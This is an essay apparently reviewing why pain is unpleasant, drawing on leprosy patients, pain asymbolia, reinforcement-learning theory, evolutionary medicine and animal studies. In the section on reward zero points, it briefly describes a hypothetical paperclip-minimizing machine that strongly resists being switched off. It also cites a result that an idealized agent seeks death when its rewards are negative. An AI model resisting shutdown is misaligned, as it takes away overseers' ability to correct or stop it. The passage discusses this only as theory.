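So the team made the warning hurt. They taped a coil into the patient's armpit, a warm place where leprosy usually spares the nerves, and the coil gave a harmless but painful shock. Some volunteers dropped out. Others often treated the shocks as punishment for breaking rules, perhaps because a jolt in the armpit doesn't feel like a problem in the hand. Then Brand watched Charles, one of his most conscientious volunteers, try to loosen a rusted bolt on a motorcycle engine. A shock made Charles jerk back. He considered the problem, reached into his shirt to disconnect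 the wire, forced the bolt loose, and reconnected the wire. Brand gave up the project, which had taken five years and more than a million dollars.

Brand concluded that a warning has to be unpleasant and that its owner must not be able to switch it off. Charles's behaviour supports both points, since the shock stopped him until he disconnected it. The case against sounds and lights is less clear, because the sensors wore out after a few hundred uses and short circuits set them off for no reason. Most people would learn to ignore an alarm that unreliable. The team also couldn't find a single pressure at which the warning should go off, since Brand's experiments had shown that one pound per square inch can damage skin if it lasts for hours, and that ordinary footsteps can do so if there are thousands of them. He insists that patients ignored the sounds even when the sensors worked, but he was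 writing a memoir and doesn't say how many patients tried each version.

His hospital also provides some of the best evidence that painless warnings can work. The staff taught patients to test bathwater with a thermometer, to look for sharp edges before gripping a tool, and to change their shoes at least every five hours. Surgeons at Carville performed 27 amputations in the six years before this campaign and none in the next few years. At a diabetes clinic in Atlanta, where many patients had lost feeling in their feet, amputations fell by half after doctors began asking everyone to take off their shoes and socks at each visit. Neither place had a comparison group, but both drops were large.

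Information without pain can therefore protect people if somebody keeps supplying it and a routine makes them act on it, but wild animals have nobody to remind them. Even for people, it doesn't always work. Brand gave the same sort of training to his few patients with congenital insensitivity, and afterwards found one of them, who had already lost both feet, straddling a hot car engine on his stumps while he pulled at a wrench.

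### Pain that people don't mind

Leprosy and the *SCN9A* mutations remove both the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness. To find out what the unpleasantness contributes, we need to study people who have lost only the unpleasantness.

People with pain asymbolia, who can tell where they are hurt but don't mind, come closest to having a warning of damage that doesn't hurt. Moncoucy and colleagues report the same of some patients treated for chronic pain with an anterior cingulotomy, an operation on a brain region involved in emotion.

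Morphine sometimes has a similar effect. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes a 1978 account in which people who take the drug before a pain starts feel none, while those who take it afterwards often report that the pain is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it. People who had lobotomies, operations that cut connections in the front of the brain, said much the same. A feeling can also be unpleasant without being painful. After a stroke, one German patient could not feel heat normally on one side of his body. When researchers applied enough heat to his arm, he became agitated and described a clearly unpleasant feeling, but he wouldn't call it burning or even slight pain.

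Together, these cases are fairly good evidence that people can feel the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness, but much weaker evidence that the unpleasantness is what protects them. Only the asymbolia reports describe patients failing to look after themselves, and those patients' brain damage may have removed more than a feeling. A patient on morphine is usually in bed being cared for, so his behaviour can't show what he would do at a hot stove. Lobotomies often made people passive in general, so a lobotomised patient might neglect a wound for that reason alone. The evidence also relies on what patients say, and one who calls a pain "as intense as ever" but doesn't mind it may not mean what the rest of us mean by an intense pain.

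Branwen's own table of types of pain doesn't fit the simple story either. It lists asymbolia as useless but lobotomy and the morphine effect as useful, even though all three lack the unpleasantness.

### When the plan is wrong

Branwen's main argument for why pain is unpleasant, which doesn't depend on these patients, starts from a mind that the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella imagined in 2005. In this mind, feelings always agree with the best plan. If a creature with such a mind had to run across hot desert sand to reach water, running would feel good because it was the right thing to do. The creature would never feel torn between what it wanted to do and what hurt.

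But the creature has only its own plan to go by. The sand may be hotter than it thought, or the water may be further away or not there at all. If its feelings come from the plan, they will be wrong whenever the plan is wrong, and it may run contentedly until the sand cripples it.

Suppose reaching the water is worth 10, each minute of burning feet subtracts 1, and stepping onto cool ground, which the runner can do at any time, is worth 0. At first the runner is certain that the water is five minutes away, so running is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Five minutes later there is no water, and the runner thinks there is a one in two chance of finding it in the next five minutes. Going on is now worth 5 − 5 = 0. After another five minutes the chance is down to one in four, going on is worth 2.5 − 5 = −2.5, and the runner steps off the sand. Without the pain, going on would be worth 10, then 5, then 2.5, then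 1.25, and the runner would never stop because the value would never reach zero.

The penalty for damaging the feet has to come from the feet rather than from the plan. This is why Branwen treats painfulness as a check on an animal's plans that the animal can't ignore. He doesn't think pain should always override the plan. People put up with a vaccination needle, and someone with a trapped hand may even saw it off to stay alive. But if the expected benefit doesn't arrive, the pain continues and eventually changes the person's mind.

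Knowing that burns are harmful and planning around them could be enough for Morsella's creature, as long as it judged the harm correctly. Charles's case suggests that it might not. He knew what the glove was for and had volunteered to wear it, but he still decided that one bolt was worth the risk. If he had injured his hand without feeling it, the injury would have given him no reason to reconsider.

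### Putting up with pain and switching it off

People often override pain, and not only in emergencies. Brand watched Ethiopians sit calmly without an anaesthetic while a dentist worked at a decaying tooth with forceps. Such cases don't refute the argument, because it doesn't require pain to be impossible to override. An animal that could never put up with pain could not drag itself out of a thorn bush, so selection should not have produced one.

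The argument needs a more modest claim, that an animal can act despite a pain but can't easily switch it off. Someone who runs on a sore ankle keeps feeling the pain, and goes on only while the race seems worth it. Once Charles had disconnected the wire, he felt no pain, however long he worked on the bolt.

Drugs let other people do what Charles did. The basketball player Bob Gross had a badly injured ankle, and before a game his team's doctor injected a strong painkiller into three places in his foot. During the game a bone in the ankle broke with a snap heard throughout the arena. Gross ran up and down the court twice before he fell, and the injury ended his career early. In Chicago, Brand visited a ward of 37 patients with severe frostbite. Their doctor told him they all had somewhere to sleep, but alcohol or drugs had stopped them from feeling the cold, so they had fallen asleep in the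 snow.

Pain that can't be switched off can continue even when there is nothing useful to do about it. People with chronic pain may suffer for years without learning anything that protects them. Yossarian could fairly ask for a switch that works only when the danger has passed, and the body does turn pain down by itself in some circumstances. But a switch that animals could use whenever they liked would be risky, because they would often most want to use it when they were about to hurt themselves.

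### Could an urge to stop do the job without unpleasantness?

One more design is possible. Evolution might have wired in a powerful urge to avoid damage, with nothing unpleasant about it.

Parts of the body already work somewhat like this. Brand was once looking up for a singing bird when his foot slipped over the edge of a pavement and his ankle began to twist. Before he knew what was happening, his front thigh muscle went slack, his knee gave way and he fell. He believed this reflex had saved him from a bad sprain. Feet also make subtler adjustments. A physical therapist at Carville ran eight miles along the hospital's corridors, stopping every two miles so that Brand could test his stride with a sock full of tiny dye capsules that burst under pressure. His weight moved from the inner to the outer side of the foot as he ran, though his mind was on his jogging. When leprosy patients wore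 the socks on much shorter runs, the pressure stayed in the same places throughout.

So a good deal of protection needs no unpleasantness, including some that overrides what the person is trying to do. But a reflex takes little of the situation into account. Falling over saved Brand's ankle on a pavement, but it might have killed him on a cliff path. To do what pain does, the urge would have to compete with the animal's other motives, last as long as the danger, be impossible for the animal to turn off, and make the animal less likely to repeat the mistake.

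Branwen thinks that such an urge is the painfulness of pain, just as an itch is an ordinary sensation together with an urge to scratch. On his view, Yossarian's doorbell would work only if people couldn't stand to leave it ringing, and then it would be a kind of pain. Someone who disagrees has to hold that the whole urge could be present without being unpleasant. Whether it would have to be felt at all is a further question. The patients can't settle this, because those with asymbolia seem to have lost both the unpleasantness and the urge. A better test would be someone who pulled away from a flame, avoided it the next day, and sincerely reported that it had never bothered them.

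## Why have both pain and pleasure?

A warning of damage might only need to feel less pleasant than the alternative. An animal could feel wonderful when it ate, good when it rested and slightly good when it burned itself, and it would still have a reason to leave the fire. Or everything could hurt, with eating hurting least. People don't seem to work either way. They sort feelings into good and bad, with something like a zero in between, and it isn't obvious what the zero is for.

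### Moving the zero

Tomasik, in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), considers a learner whose life lasts a fixed number of steps, *T*. At each step it acts and receives a reward, and it tries to make the total as large as possible. Now add the same constant *c* to every reward. The new total is

(*r*₁ + *c*) + (*r*₂ + *c*) + … + (*r*_T + *c*) = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T) + *Tc*.

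Adding a constant *c* to every reward over a fixed life of *T* steps raises the total for every plan by the same amount, *Tc*, so the learner's best plan stays the same. For example, if a careful plan brings −1 per step for ten steps and a careless one brings −4, their totals are −10 and −40. Adding 5 to every reward changes the totals to +40 and +10. Every reward is now positive, and the careful plan is still ahead by 30.

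The same holds if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, as long as the learner can't change how long it lives. Such a learner would make the same choices on a reward scale from −10 to 0 as on one from 0 to 10. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also makes no difference to an agent that knows its environment perfectly, according to *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), but reversing every reward's sign generally does.

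### When a life can end early

Adding a constant to every reward matters for real animals because they can shorten or lengthen their lives, and an animal that lives longer receives the constant more times. Suppose a learner can either live for ten more steps, with a reward of −1 at each, or end its life immediately, for a total of 0. Living totals −10, so ending its life immediately is better. If we add 2 to the reward at each step, living totals +10 and becomes the better choice, even though the differences in reward between the ten steps haven't changed.

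Where zero falls also affects less drastic choices. A life of three steps with a reward of 4 each totals 12, and a life of ten steps with a reward of 1 each totals 10, so a learner would choose the shorter life. Adding 1 to every reward changes the totals to 15 and 20, so the learner would choose the longer life instead. In principle, natural selection could adjust how readily an animal risks its life for a meal by shifting the zero point.

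All this depends on counting death as 0. If death counted as −100, the first learner would accept its ten steps at −1 rather than die. Tomasik notes that a learner can never correct its starting value for death. A programmer has to set that value, and an animal would have to inherit it.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a similar result for an idealised agent. It represents death as missing probability. If the chances of everything the agent might observe next add up to 0.9, the agent has a 0.1 chance of observing nothing ever again. Death is always worth 0, even if all the other rewards are raised or lowered. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is therefore the worst possible outcome and the agent avoids actions that make it certain, but if they lie between −1 and 0, death is the best possible outcome and the agent seeks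 it.

Tomasik is unconvinced that the boundary between felt pain and felt pleasure lies at the same place, so that a feeling is bad if the creature would rather have no experience at all. He writes that pain and pleasure would still feel different to him if he knew exactly when he was going to die, and a simple learner has no concept of death.

Wanting to stay alive is also a poor guide to whether life feels good. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines a machine whose goal is to minimize the number of paperclips in the universe, and which scores −1 for each one. Its score is always negative, but it strongly resists being switched off, because the paperclips would remain and nobody would be removing them.

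### Seeking and avoiding

Tomasik finds it more plausible that the difference between pain and pleasure lies in what a creature seeks and what it avoids. A bad experience is one the creature tries to escape and to have less of in future, which is close to Spencer's definition of pain. Vomiting may be the best response to eating spoiled food, but it should still feel bad, for the same reason that the nausea from the berry does.

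In his lecture notes on Marvin Minsky's *The Emotion Machine*, the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert shows how hard it is to replace avoidance with reward. He imagines a robot that learns only from pleasure. If it enjoys taking care of an injured leg, it will probably try to injure its legs. If it enjoys narrowly escaping injury, it will look for danger. Its designers could make it happier the safer it feels, but then it might neglect an accidental injury. Schubert thinks the problem may be solvable, though not easily.

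The first design failed because it scored injury above health, not because it rewarded the robot instead of punishing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot scores 0 for an ordinary hour and 2 for an hour of tending a damaged leg, so a five-hour repair is worth 10. The designers can remove this incentive to get injured by raising an ordinary hour to 3 and giving 1 for an hour of ignoring the damage. Every score is now positive, and the robot does best by staying healthy and next best by tending its leg. Subtracting 3 from each score gives 0 for health, −1 for tending the leg and −2 for ignoring it. This is an ordinary scheme for punishing injury, and over a fixed lifespan it produces the same behaviour.

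Seeking and avoiding are also hard to tell apart. When a hungry animal looks for food, it is also trying to avoid hunger. *Avoiding Punishment Is Its Own Reward* (Gross, 2006) describes a similar puzzle. A monkey that has learned to press a button to avoid a bitter drink may keep pressing it long after it last tasted the drink. An unrewarded habit should fade, but this one makes sense if avoiding the drink is itself rewarding. In that case, the monkey is seeking a reward as well as avoiding the drink.

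Tomasik also suggests that pleasure means things are good enough and pain means something has to change. A simple learner has no level of reward that is good enough, because it always prefers more, whereas a person can be content without music even though music would be nicer. On this view, the zero point between pain and pleasure would matter even in a life of fixed length, because it would mark when to stop looking for something better. However, a dental patient in pain is right to stay in the chair. Tomasik replies that the patient still wishes the pain would stop and is suppressing the wish. That seems right, but the explanation is then about what people want rather than what they do.

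### Gradients of well-being

The philosopher David Pearce has proposed that future minds could do without pain. "Gradients of well-being", meaning good feelings of greater or lesser strength, would motivate them instead. A person with such a mind who touched a hot stove would still feel good, but much less so, and the drop would make her pull her hand away.

The main objection, in Schubert's notes, is that if every feeling moves up the scale and behaviour stays the same, an injured robot will still yell for help as though it were suffering, so the pain doesn't seem to have gone. Tomasik agrees because, as a functionalist, he thinks a state's role in the mind determines whether it is painful. Someone who thinks painfulness depends on something else, such as brain chemistry, could accept that two creatures behave identically while only one suffers.

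Pearce's proposal is easier to defend if behaviour may change a little. A teacher can get good results in mathematics by entertaining students or by threatening to fail them, but the threats cause more misery. Some people are cheerful nearly all the time and hold down jobs like anyone else. Jo Cameron managed for 66 years with little pain and apparently little anxiety, though she burned herself without noticing. Tomasik expects a working civilisation will always need some systems that react to bad news much as animals in pain do, but he thinks it could have far less suffering than ours.

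Another objection is that pleasure requires pain for comparison. People get used to comfort, but some are severely depressed all their lives and others are almost always happy, so pleasure and pain evidently don't have to balance. Tomasik adds a thought experiment in which somebody gives a mind false memories of a bad past and resets it every few seconds. The mind would always feel that things had just improved, even though the bad past never happened.

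Perhaps we already live on gradients of pleasure and mislabel the lower levels as pain. Tomasik tries scoring a severe headache at +1042, a mild one at +1046, no headache at +1047 and pleasant music at +1048. A person's choices between these experiences can't rule the scores out, but the scores don't explain why people describe severe pain and intense pleasure as opposites.

### Two signals may be cheaper than one

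Tomasik favours a more mundane explanation. A computer can store a negative number, but a nerve cell can't fire fewer than zero times a second. If one group of cells had to represent everything from pain to pleasure, it would need a fairly high rate for "neutral" so that the rate could fall to signal pain. Suppose neutral is 10 impulses per moment, pleasure is 15 and pain is 5. Seven neutral moments, one pleasant one and two painful ones would take 95 impulses. If pleasure and pain had separate groups, each firing 5 impulses when active and none otherwise, the same ten moments would take 15. The single group also can't represent any pain worse than the level it signals by falling silent, while a separate pain system can signal worse pain by firing faster.

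This fits the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that emotions use energy, so making fire painful takes less energy than making everything except fire more pleasant. Some physiological evidence also supports separate systems. Nakatani and colleagues (2009), whom Tomasik quotes, found that when crickets learn from water as a reward and salt water as a punishment, the chemical octopamine signals reward and dopamine signals punishment. In mammals, dopamine signals reward but may also play a part in some learning from punishment, so the separation isn't complete. The argument about energy is a guess, and Tomasik says he remains very confused about the subject. If he is right, the gap between pain and pleasure is partly an accident of how nerve cells work.

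### A missed meal and a fatal bite

The dangers behind pain and the opportunities behind pleasure are not symmetrical, although this report has so far treated pain and pleasure as mirror images. An animal that misses a meal can usually find another, but one that a predator catches has no more chances. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called this the life-dinner principle in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). In a line they adapted from Aesop, the rabbit runs faster than the fox because it is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner.

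Their principle is about how populations evolve over many generations, and it doesn't directly imply anything about what a rabbit or a fox feels. Slow rabbits die, whereas slow foxes go hungry but may still breed, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits and they may out-evolve the foxes.

A similar calculation does apply to one animal's choices, though. Suppose a rabbit can expect to leave two more offspring, a mouthful of clover would raise that number by 0.01, and being caught by a fox would reduce it to zero. The clover is worth eating only if the chance of being caught is below about 0.01 ÷ 2, or half a percent. A rabbit may therefore be right to bolt at every rustle, even though nearly all of them are harmless. The calculation changes for a starving rabbit, because the clover may be worth almost as much as escaping the fox.

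This is a good reason for signs of danger to count for more than an ordinary meal, but it doesn't yet justify having two scales, because +1 for the clover and −200 for the fox fit on one.

### Do animals and people learn more from bad outcomes?

Tomasik quotes a review of some early experiments in which rats had to choose between two options. Rats that were only punished for mistakes learned faster than rats that were only rewarded for correct choices. People given two options also learned more from being told they were wrong than from being told they were right. Bees learn faster when they are punished for wrong choices as well as rewarded for right ones.

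But with two options, "wrong" is more informative than "right". It rules out the learner's guess about the rule and shows that the other option was correct, while "right" may only mean that a mistaken guess happened to give the correct answer. When Buss and Buss (1956) gave people four categories to choose from, the advantage of negative feedback disappeared. In people with Parkinson's disease, drugs that replace dopamine reversed the advantage. These studies therefore don't establish that bad outcomes weigh more in general.

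Avoidance may instead be more persistent. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* reports that people relied more on working out the consequences of each action when pursuing rewards (p < 0.001), and more on sticking to their goal when avoiding punishment, whether or not that goal was currently useful (p = 0.026, which is fairly weak evidence). This resembles the monkey's button-pressing, and it is what we would expect if forgetting a danger does more harm than fearing one that has gone. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* notes that there is still little evidence about how the two kinds of learning interact in people, although a decision such as whether to cycle to work under a cloudy sky involves both.

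Punishment doesn't always help machines, either. *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2017) found that a form of nociception improved a robot's learning and reduced its errors, but that punishment as programmers typically use it may worsen learning on every relevant measure.

### Keeping separate accounts

Suppose an animal is bitten at a waterhole, an outcome worth −5, and then drinks there safely four times, each worth +1. If it keeps one estimate that starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way towards each new outcome, the estimate falls to −1 after the bite and rises to 0.18 after the fourth drink. If it keeps one estimate for rewards and another for punishments, they end at 0.59 and −0.41, which also add up to 0.18. Keeping two estimates therefore helps only if the animal treats them differently, for instance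 by counting punishment double when it is unsure of its surroundings. The total for the waterhole is then −0.23, so the animal stays away.

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, tested a learning method of this sort called MaxPain. Q-learning, an ordinary method, scores a position by the best outcome that can follow from it. A path along a cliff edge can therefore score well, because the best outcome is to walk on without falling. MaxPain also predicts the worst outcome that can follow, and combines the two predictions. Suppose the cliff path scores 8 for reward and −9 for its worst case, while a slightly longer inland path scores 7 and −2. If the two predictions count equally, the totals are −1 for the cliff path and 5 for the inland path, so the learner goes inland.

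They tested the method on a simple grid and on a version of a standard problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley, and they report that it made early learning much safer. These are toy problems, but early safety matters most to an animal because it can die only once.

MaxPain learned its two predictions independently, but reward and punishment systems in brains influence each other. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, therefore designed a version in which the reward-seeking and pain-avoiding parts each start from the other's preferences. In simulated robot navigation, this version was safer and more stable than three earlier methods and performed the task about as well.

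*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which Seymour also worked on, describes a more detailed study. A simulated learner had an ordinary system that combined rewards and punishments, plus a separate fear system that learned only from punishments and pushed it to withdraw. It had to cross a grid with painful squares, worth −0.1 each, to reach a goal worth +1. With the fear system's weight at 0.5, the learner suffered less pain but took longer to reach the goal. At 0.9, it lost track of the goal, wandered about, and did badly on both pain and speed. The best compromise was a weight that started high and fell as the learner's surroundings became more predictable. With this changing weight, the learner was almost as safe as at 0.5 and much quicker.

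In another maze, the learner could take an easy reward of 0.1, or cross painful squares with a total penalty of at least 0.5 to get a reward of 1. The larger reward was slightly better overall, but a strong fear system made the learner choose the smaller one. Mahajan and colleagues see this as a way to limit losses, since the later gain can't erase the memory of the pain. They also suggest that fear that stays strong once the danger is predictable could help explain anxiety and chronic pain.

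They then tested 28 people in virtual reality, where each person had to touch or draw back from a jellyfish to avoid an electric shock. People received about 89 shocks in 240 trials, compared with the 120 expected by chance. Simple measures of choices and reaction times showed no significant effect of fear. A model with an adjustable fear system did fit the data better than one with a fixed fear system, but adding a general tendency to reach for the jellyfish improved the fit more.

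Mahajan and colleagues don't claim that a separate fear system is necessary, because a single system that gave punishments more weight might behave in much the same way. In the waterhole example, a single estimate would also have ended at −0.23 if the bite had counted as −10 from the start. The advantage of separate estimates is that an animal can change how much a past bite matters without being bitten again.

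## Does pain grow with what is at stake?

The animal at the waterhole would drink there again if the bite counted as −5, but stay away if it counted as −10. The claim that intensity follows the stakes is about which number natural selection should favour. A pain should be strong enough to outweigh any benefit that isn't worth the expected harm, but not so strong that the animal gives up benefits that are worth it.

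Suppose an animal wants berries from a thorn bush, and can reach some only by scratching a leg and others only by scratching an eye. A mouthful of berries adds 2 units of fitness. A scratched leg lowers fitness by 0.5 units on average. A scratched eye lowers it by 50 on average, because one such scratch in ten blinds the eye, and losing the eye's sight lowers fitness by 500. Given these invented numbers, the animal should accept the scratched leg and leave the berries that would scratch its eye.

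If both scratches felt as bad as a loss of 0.5, the animal would go after all the berries and end up 48 units worse off for each mouthful that got its eye scratched. If both felt as bad as a loss of 50, it would protect its eyes but also leave the easy berries, missing out on 1.5 units each time. Pains of 0.5 and 50 lead to the right choice in both cases. They also work when the animal is close to starving and a mouthful is worth 100, because it should then take the berries even if its eye gets scratched.

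But the pains don't have to be exactly proportional to the harm. If a mouthful is never worth more than 2, an eye pain of 3 works as well as one of 50. Exact proportions matter only when an animal has to weigh the same injury against benefits of very different sizes, and they are possible only if its strongest feelings can be intense enough. So we can predict the order of pains more confidently than their ratios. A scratched eye should hurt more than a scratched leg, but not necessarily a hundred times more.

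### Why most alarms should be false

The costs in the thorn bush were at least predictable. The rabbit that bolts at every rustle doesn't know whether there is any danger at all, and Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives a general rule for such cases. A noise in the grass could be a lion. Running away costs 100 calories, an attack costs the equivalent of 10,000, and running gives complete protection. Running is therefore worthwhile if

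probability of a lion × 10,000 > 100,

which means whenever the probability is above 1 percent. Only the ratio matters, so a loss of 100 and a cost of 1 give the same threshold.

If an animal hears 100 noises that each have a 2 percent chance of being a lion, it uses 10,000 calories by running from all of them and loses 20,000 on average by ignoring them. Running every time is the better policy, even though about 98 of the 100 runs are unnecessary. For the same reason, people put up with smoke detectors that go off when they burn toast.

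Nesse writes that 99 percent of the responses in his example will be false alarms, but that is true only for noises right at the threshold. The animal also runs from noises that are much more likely to be a lion, so the overall share is lower. The threshold is also correct only if running protects the animal completely, which few responses do. If running prevented only half of the expected loss, the threshold would rise to 2 percent, and if it prevented none, no probability would justify running.

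Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, apply the principle to pain, arguing that too much pain usually harms fitness less than too little. They argue that this helps explain why people can so often take painkillers safely. That safety is weaker evidence than it looks, because a patient who takes a painkiller for a broken arm usually also has a cast and a doctor's instructions to protect it. Painkillers also aren't always safe. Nesse and Schulkin note that people with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to wear out their joints faster.

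Nesse's inequality covers only whether to respond, not how strongly. A smoke detector, for example, is as loud for burnt toast as for a house fire. To predict intensity, we have to add the assumption that pain grows with the expected harm that a response can prevent. A 2 percent chance of losing 10,000 should then hurt about as much as a certain loss of 200. A single bad stomach cramp that turns out to be harmless is therefore no evidence against the idea, if cramps that felt the same were sometimes signs of poisoning. A fair test has to compare kinds of pain over many occasions.

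### Eyes, skin and brain

One such comparison is between skin and the cornea, the clear layer at the front of the eye. The cornea has 300 to 600 times as many nerves for its area as skin, with about 7,000 damage detectors per square millimetre, according to *Neuronal Changes in the Diabetic Cornea*. It also needs more protection than most skin, since it can't grow a callus like the sole of a foot. *Corneal Innervation Research at a Crossroads* points out that the cornea has to stay transparent while only a film of tears separates it from grit, heat and germs.

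But a high density of nerves makes the eye react to less, since even a tiny speck is likely to touch a nerve ending. It doesn't show that the pain is intense. The brain also receives fewer separate signals than the density suggests, because a single nerve cell can have between 200 and 3,000 endings in the cornea, as *Corneal Sensitivity in Keratoconus* reports. *The Therapeutic Potential of Insulin Eye Drops in Neurotrophic Keratopathy* explains that the nerves also trigger tears and blinking and release substances that maintain the surface, and that a cornea with damaged nerves can develop wounds that don't heal, or even a hole. An eye would therefore need many of these nerves even if scratches hardly hurt. The cornea is good evidence that the body sets a lower threshold where damage is more serious, but it only suggests that the pain is also more intense there.

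The outside and inside of the body differ in a similar way. In most mammals, the thin fibres that mostly carry pain outnumber the thicker ones by three or four to one in skin nerves, but the two kinds are about equally common in nerves to muscles and joints. Smith, Park and Lewin (2020), in *Independent evolution of pain insensitivity in African mole-rats*, suggest that skin has more of the thin fibres because it constantly meets things that could damage it.

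Some tissues hardly hurt when someone cuts them. The Hospital's *Pain and Shock* (1917), an article in a British medical weekly, lists the internal organs, the muscles and the brain. It was wrong about muscles, since tearing one hurts, but surgeons do operate on the brains of awake patients after numbing the scalp. Few injuries are more dangerous than a cut in the brain, so if pain followed danger, such a cut should be among the most painful. A defender of that idea can answer that anything sharp has to go through the scalp first, which hurts a great deal, and that pain from the brain itself would come too late to help. This is plausible, and it fits the point that a useless response is never worth making. It also means that pain should follow only the harm that a response can still prevent.

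### The same wound in different circumstances

During the Second World War, the American doctor Henry Beecher questioned 215 seriously wounded soldiers in Italy. *Pain in men wounded in battle* (Beecher, 1946) covered men with one of five kinds of severe wound, such as a compound fracture or a penetrated abdomen, and left out anyone who was confused or in shock. About a third said they felt no pain and another quarter said they felt only slight pain, according to The Conversation's *Emotions affect how pain feels, as soldiers know only too well*. Three-quarters didn't ask for pain relief even when Beecher's team offered it.

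The men could still feel pain. *Pain Sensitivity*, a history of the subject, quotes Beecher's remark that a badly wounded man who reported no pain from his wound would protest as vigorously as anyone at a clumsy injection. Beecher thought the soldiers' wounds hurt less than civilians' injuries because of what they meant. A wound took a soldier out of danger and into hospital, so his troubles were nearly over, or he thought they were, whereas a civilian's injury in a car accident was the start of his troubles.

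These findings count heavily against the view that pain measures damage, but they don't clearly show that it measures the stakes. A wound might have improved a soldier's prospects, but a man with a hole in his abdomen was still in great danger, and pain that kept him from moving would have helped him heal. *Pain*, an evolutionary review, gives the usual evolutionary explanation for painless wounds. It argues that pain at full strength would disable an animal under attack, so the nervous system turns pain up or down according to need. That would explain a soldier who felt nothing while running for cover. It explains Beecher's soldiers less clearly, because they were already waiting for a boat to hospital. But according to Points History, he asked them within 12 hours of their being wounded, so the effect may not have worn off.

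Rodents show the expected timing more clearly. When they smell an infected animal, they at first take longer to react to heat and later become more sensitive to it, as *Social factors and the neurobiology of pathogen avoidance* describes. Feeling less pain at first would help an animal get away, and feeling more later would help it stay on guard. (Hunger can suppress pain too.)

Seymour's *Pain*, which has the same main title as the evolutionary review, builds a theory on this variability. Seymour treats pain as a control signal that steers behaviour away from harm, both now and in future, as a reward signal steers a learning program. The strength of such a signal should depend on anything that affects what the animal ought to do. Researchers have often thought of pain as imprecise because it changes with what people think and want, but Seymour argues that it only looks imprecise if we treat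 it as a measurement of damage.

One such thing is how badly injured the animal is, which its brain can't observe directly. *Homeostasis after injury* models a brain that estimates the state of an injury from the senses and from signals in the body. In the model, the brain uses this estimate to choose between activity and rest, and to generate pain. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* describes the general task similarly, as choosing protective actions based on uncertain beliefs about the body and the world.

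Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal has hurt its ankle, which is as likely to be broken as sprained. Walking to a waterhole has a benefit of 5. The walk does no harm to a sprained ankle but does 40 units of harm to a broken one, so the expected harm is 20 and the animal should rest. Suppose also that a sprained ankle gets through a day without further swelling 60 percent of the time, and a broken one only 20 percent of the time. After one such day, the chance of a break falls to 25 percent and the expected harm of walking to 10. After a second such day, the chance falls to 10 percent and the expected harm to 4, so the animal should go to drink. If pain followed the expected harm, it would drop from 20 to 10 to 4 in two days, even though the ankle might hardly have changed.

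The theory explains why pain varies so much, but it is hard to test because almost any pain would be appropriate under some belief about the body. It makes real predictions only when researchers can set the beliefs and the stakes themselves, as they do in the laboratory, or measure them separately from the pain.

### Injured squid and hungry fish

Many animals become more sensitive for some time after an injury, which is called sensitization. If pain and similar responses grow with what is at stake, injured animals should become more sensitive because they are in more danger, and more of them should die if the sensitivity is taken away. Crook, Dickson and colleagues (2014), in *Nociceptive Sensitization Reduces Predation Risk*, tested this in squid.

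Researchers gave some squid a minor injury to one arm. Some of these squid also received a brief anaesthetic around the time of the injury, which stopped sensitization from developing. Six hours later, the researchers could measure no difference in movement between injured and uninjured squid. They then exposed the squid to black sea bass, which prey on them. The fish started chasing injured squid from further away than uninjured ones, whether or not the squid had received the anaesthetic. The sensitized squid began defending themselves earlier than uninjured squid, but the injured squid that had received the anaesthetic did not.

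NeuroDojo (2014), a biology blog, gives approximate figures from the paper's main chart. About 75 percent of the uninjured squid escaped, compared with 50 percent of the injured squid and 25 percent of the injured squid given the anaesthetic. The anaesthetic made no difference to the survival of uninjured squid, so sluggishness alone probably doesn't explain why fewer of the injured squid that received it escaped.

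This is some of the best evidence for the idea, because the team changed the squid's sensitivity and measured survival. It also fits Nesse's inequality well. An injury makes an attack more likely, so an injured squid benefits from responding to signs that a healthy one could safely ignore. But the experiment measured only when squid reacted and whether they lived, so it doesn't show whether a sensitized squid feels worse, or feels anything.

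### Animals that have lost a pain

If pain follows the stakes over evolutionary time, a species whose way of life changes should end up with different pains. Grasshopper mice in the Sonoran Desert eat bark scorpions, whose sting is agonising to people and can kill. *Structural and Functional Characterization of a Novel Scorpion Toxin that Inhibits NaV1.8* explains that the venom hurts by switching on a channel called Nav1.7 in pain-sensing nerve cells. The pain doesn't come from tissue damage. The mice get stung while they hunt, but they only groom themselves briefly and carry on.

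Rowe, Xiao and colleagues (2013) found out why in *Voltage-Gated Sodium Channel in Grasshopper Mice Defends Against Bark Scorpion Toxin*. In these mice the venom also binds to a second channel, Nav1.8, and blocks it, so the pain signal that the venom starts can't travel further. *Defensive Venoms* reports that the mice have also evolved resistance to the toxins that kill, so a sting is much less dangerous to them than to a house mouse. They would also lose a meal by responding to it. Both the lower danger and the lost meal should make the pain weaker. Rowe and colleagues add that evolution rarely reduces pain in general, probably because an animal that felt less pain of every kind would respond less to real injuries.

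Smith, Park and Lewin describe a broader test on eight species of African mole-rat and one species of root rat, another burrowing rodent. The researchers used capsaicin from chillies, an acid about as strong as lemon juice, and the substance that makes mustard oil and wasabi sting. Two species didn't react to capsaicin, three didn't react to acid, and one, the Highveld mole-rat, didn't react to the mustard substance even undiluted. Every species reacted to at least one of the three substances. The naked mole-rat, which ignores both capsaicin and acid, pulls its paws away from heat much as a mouse does.

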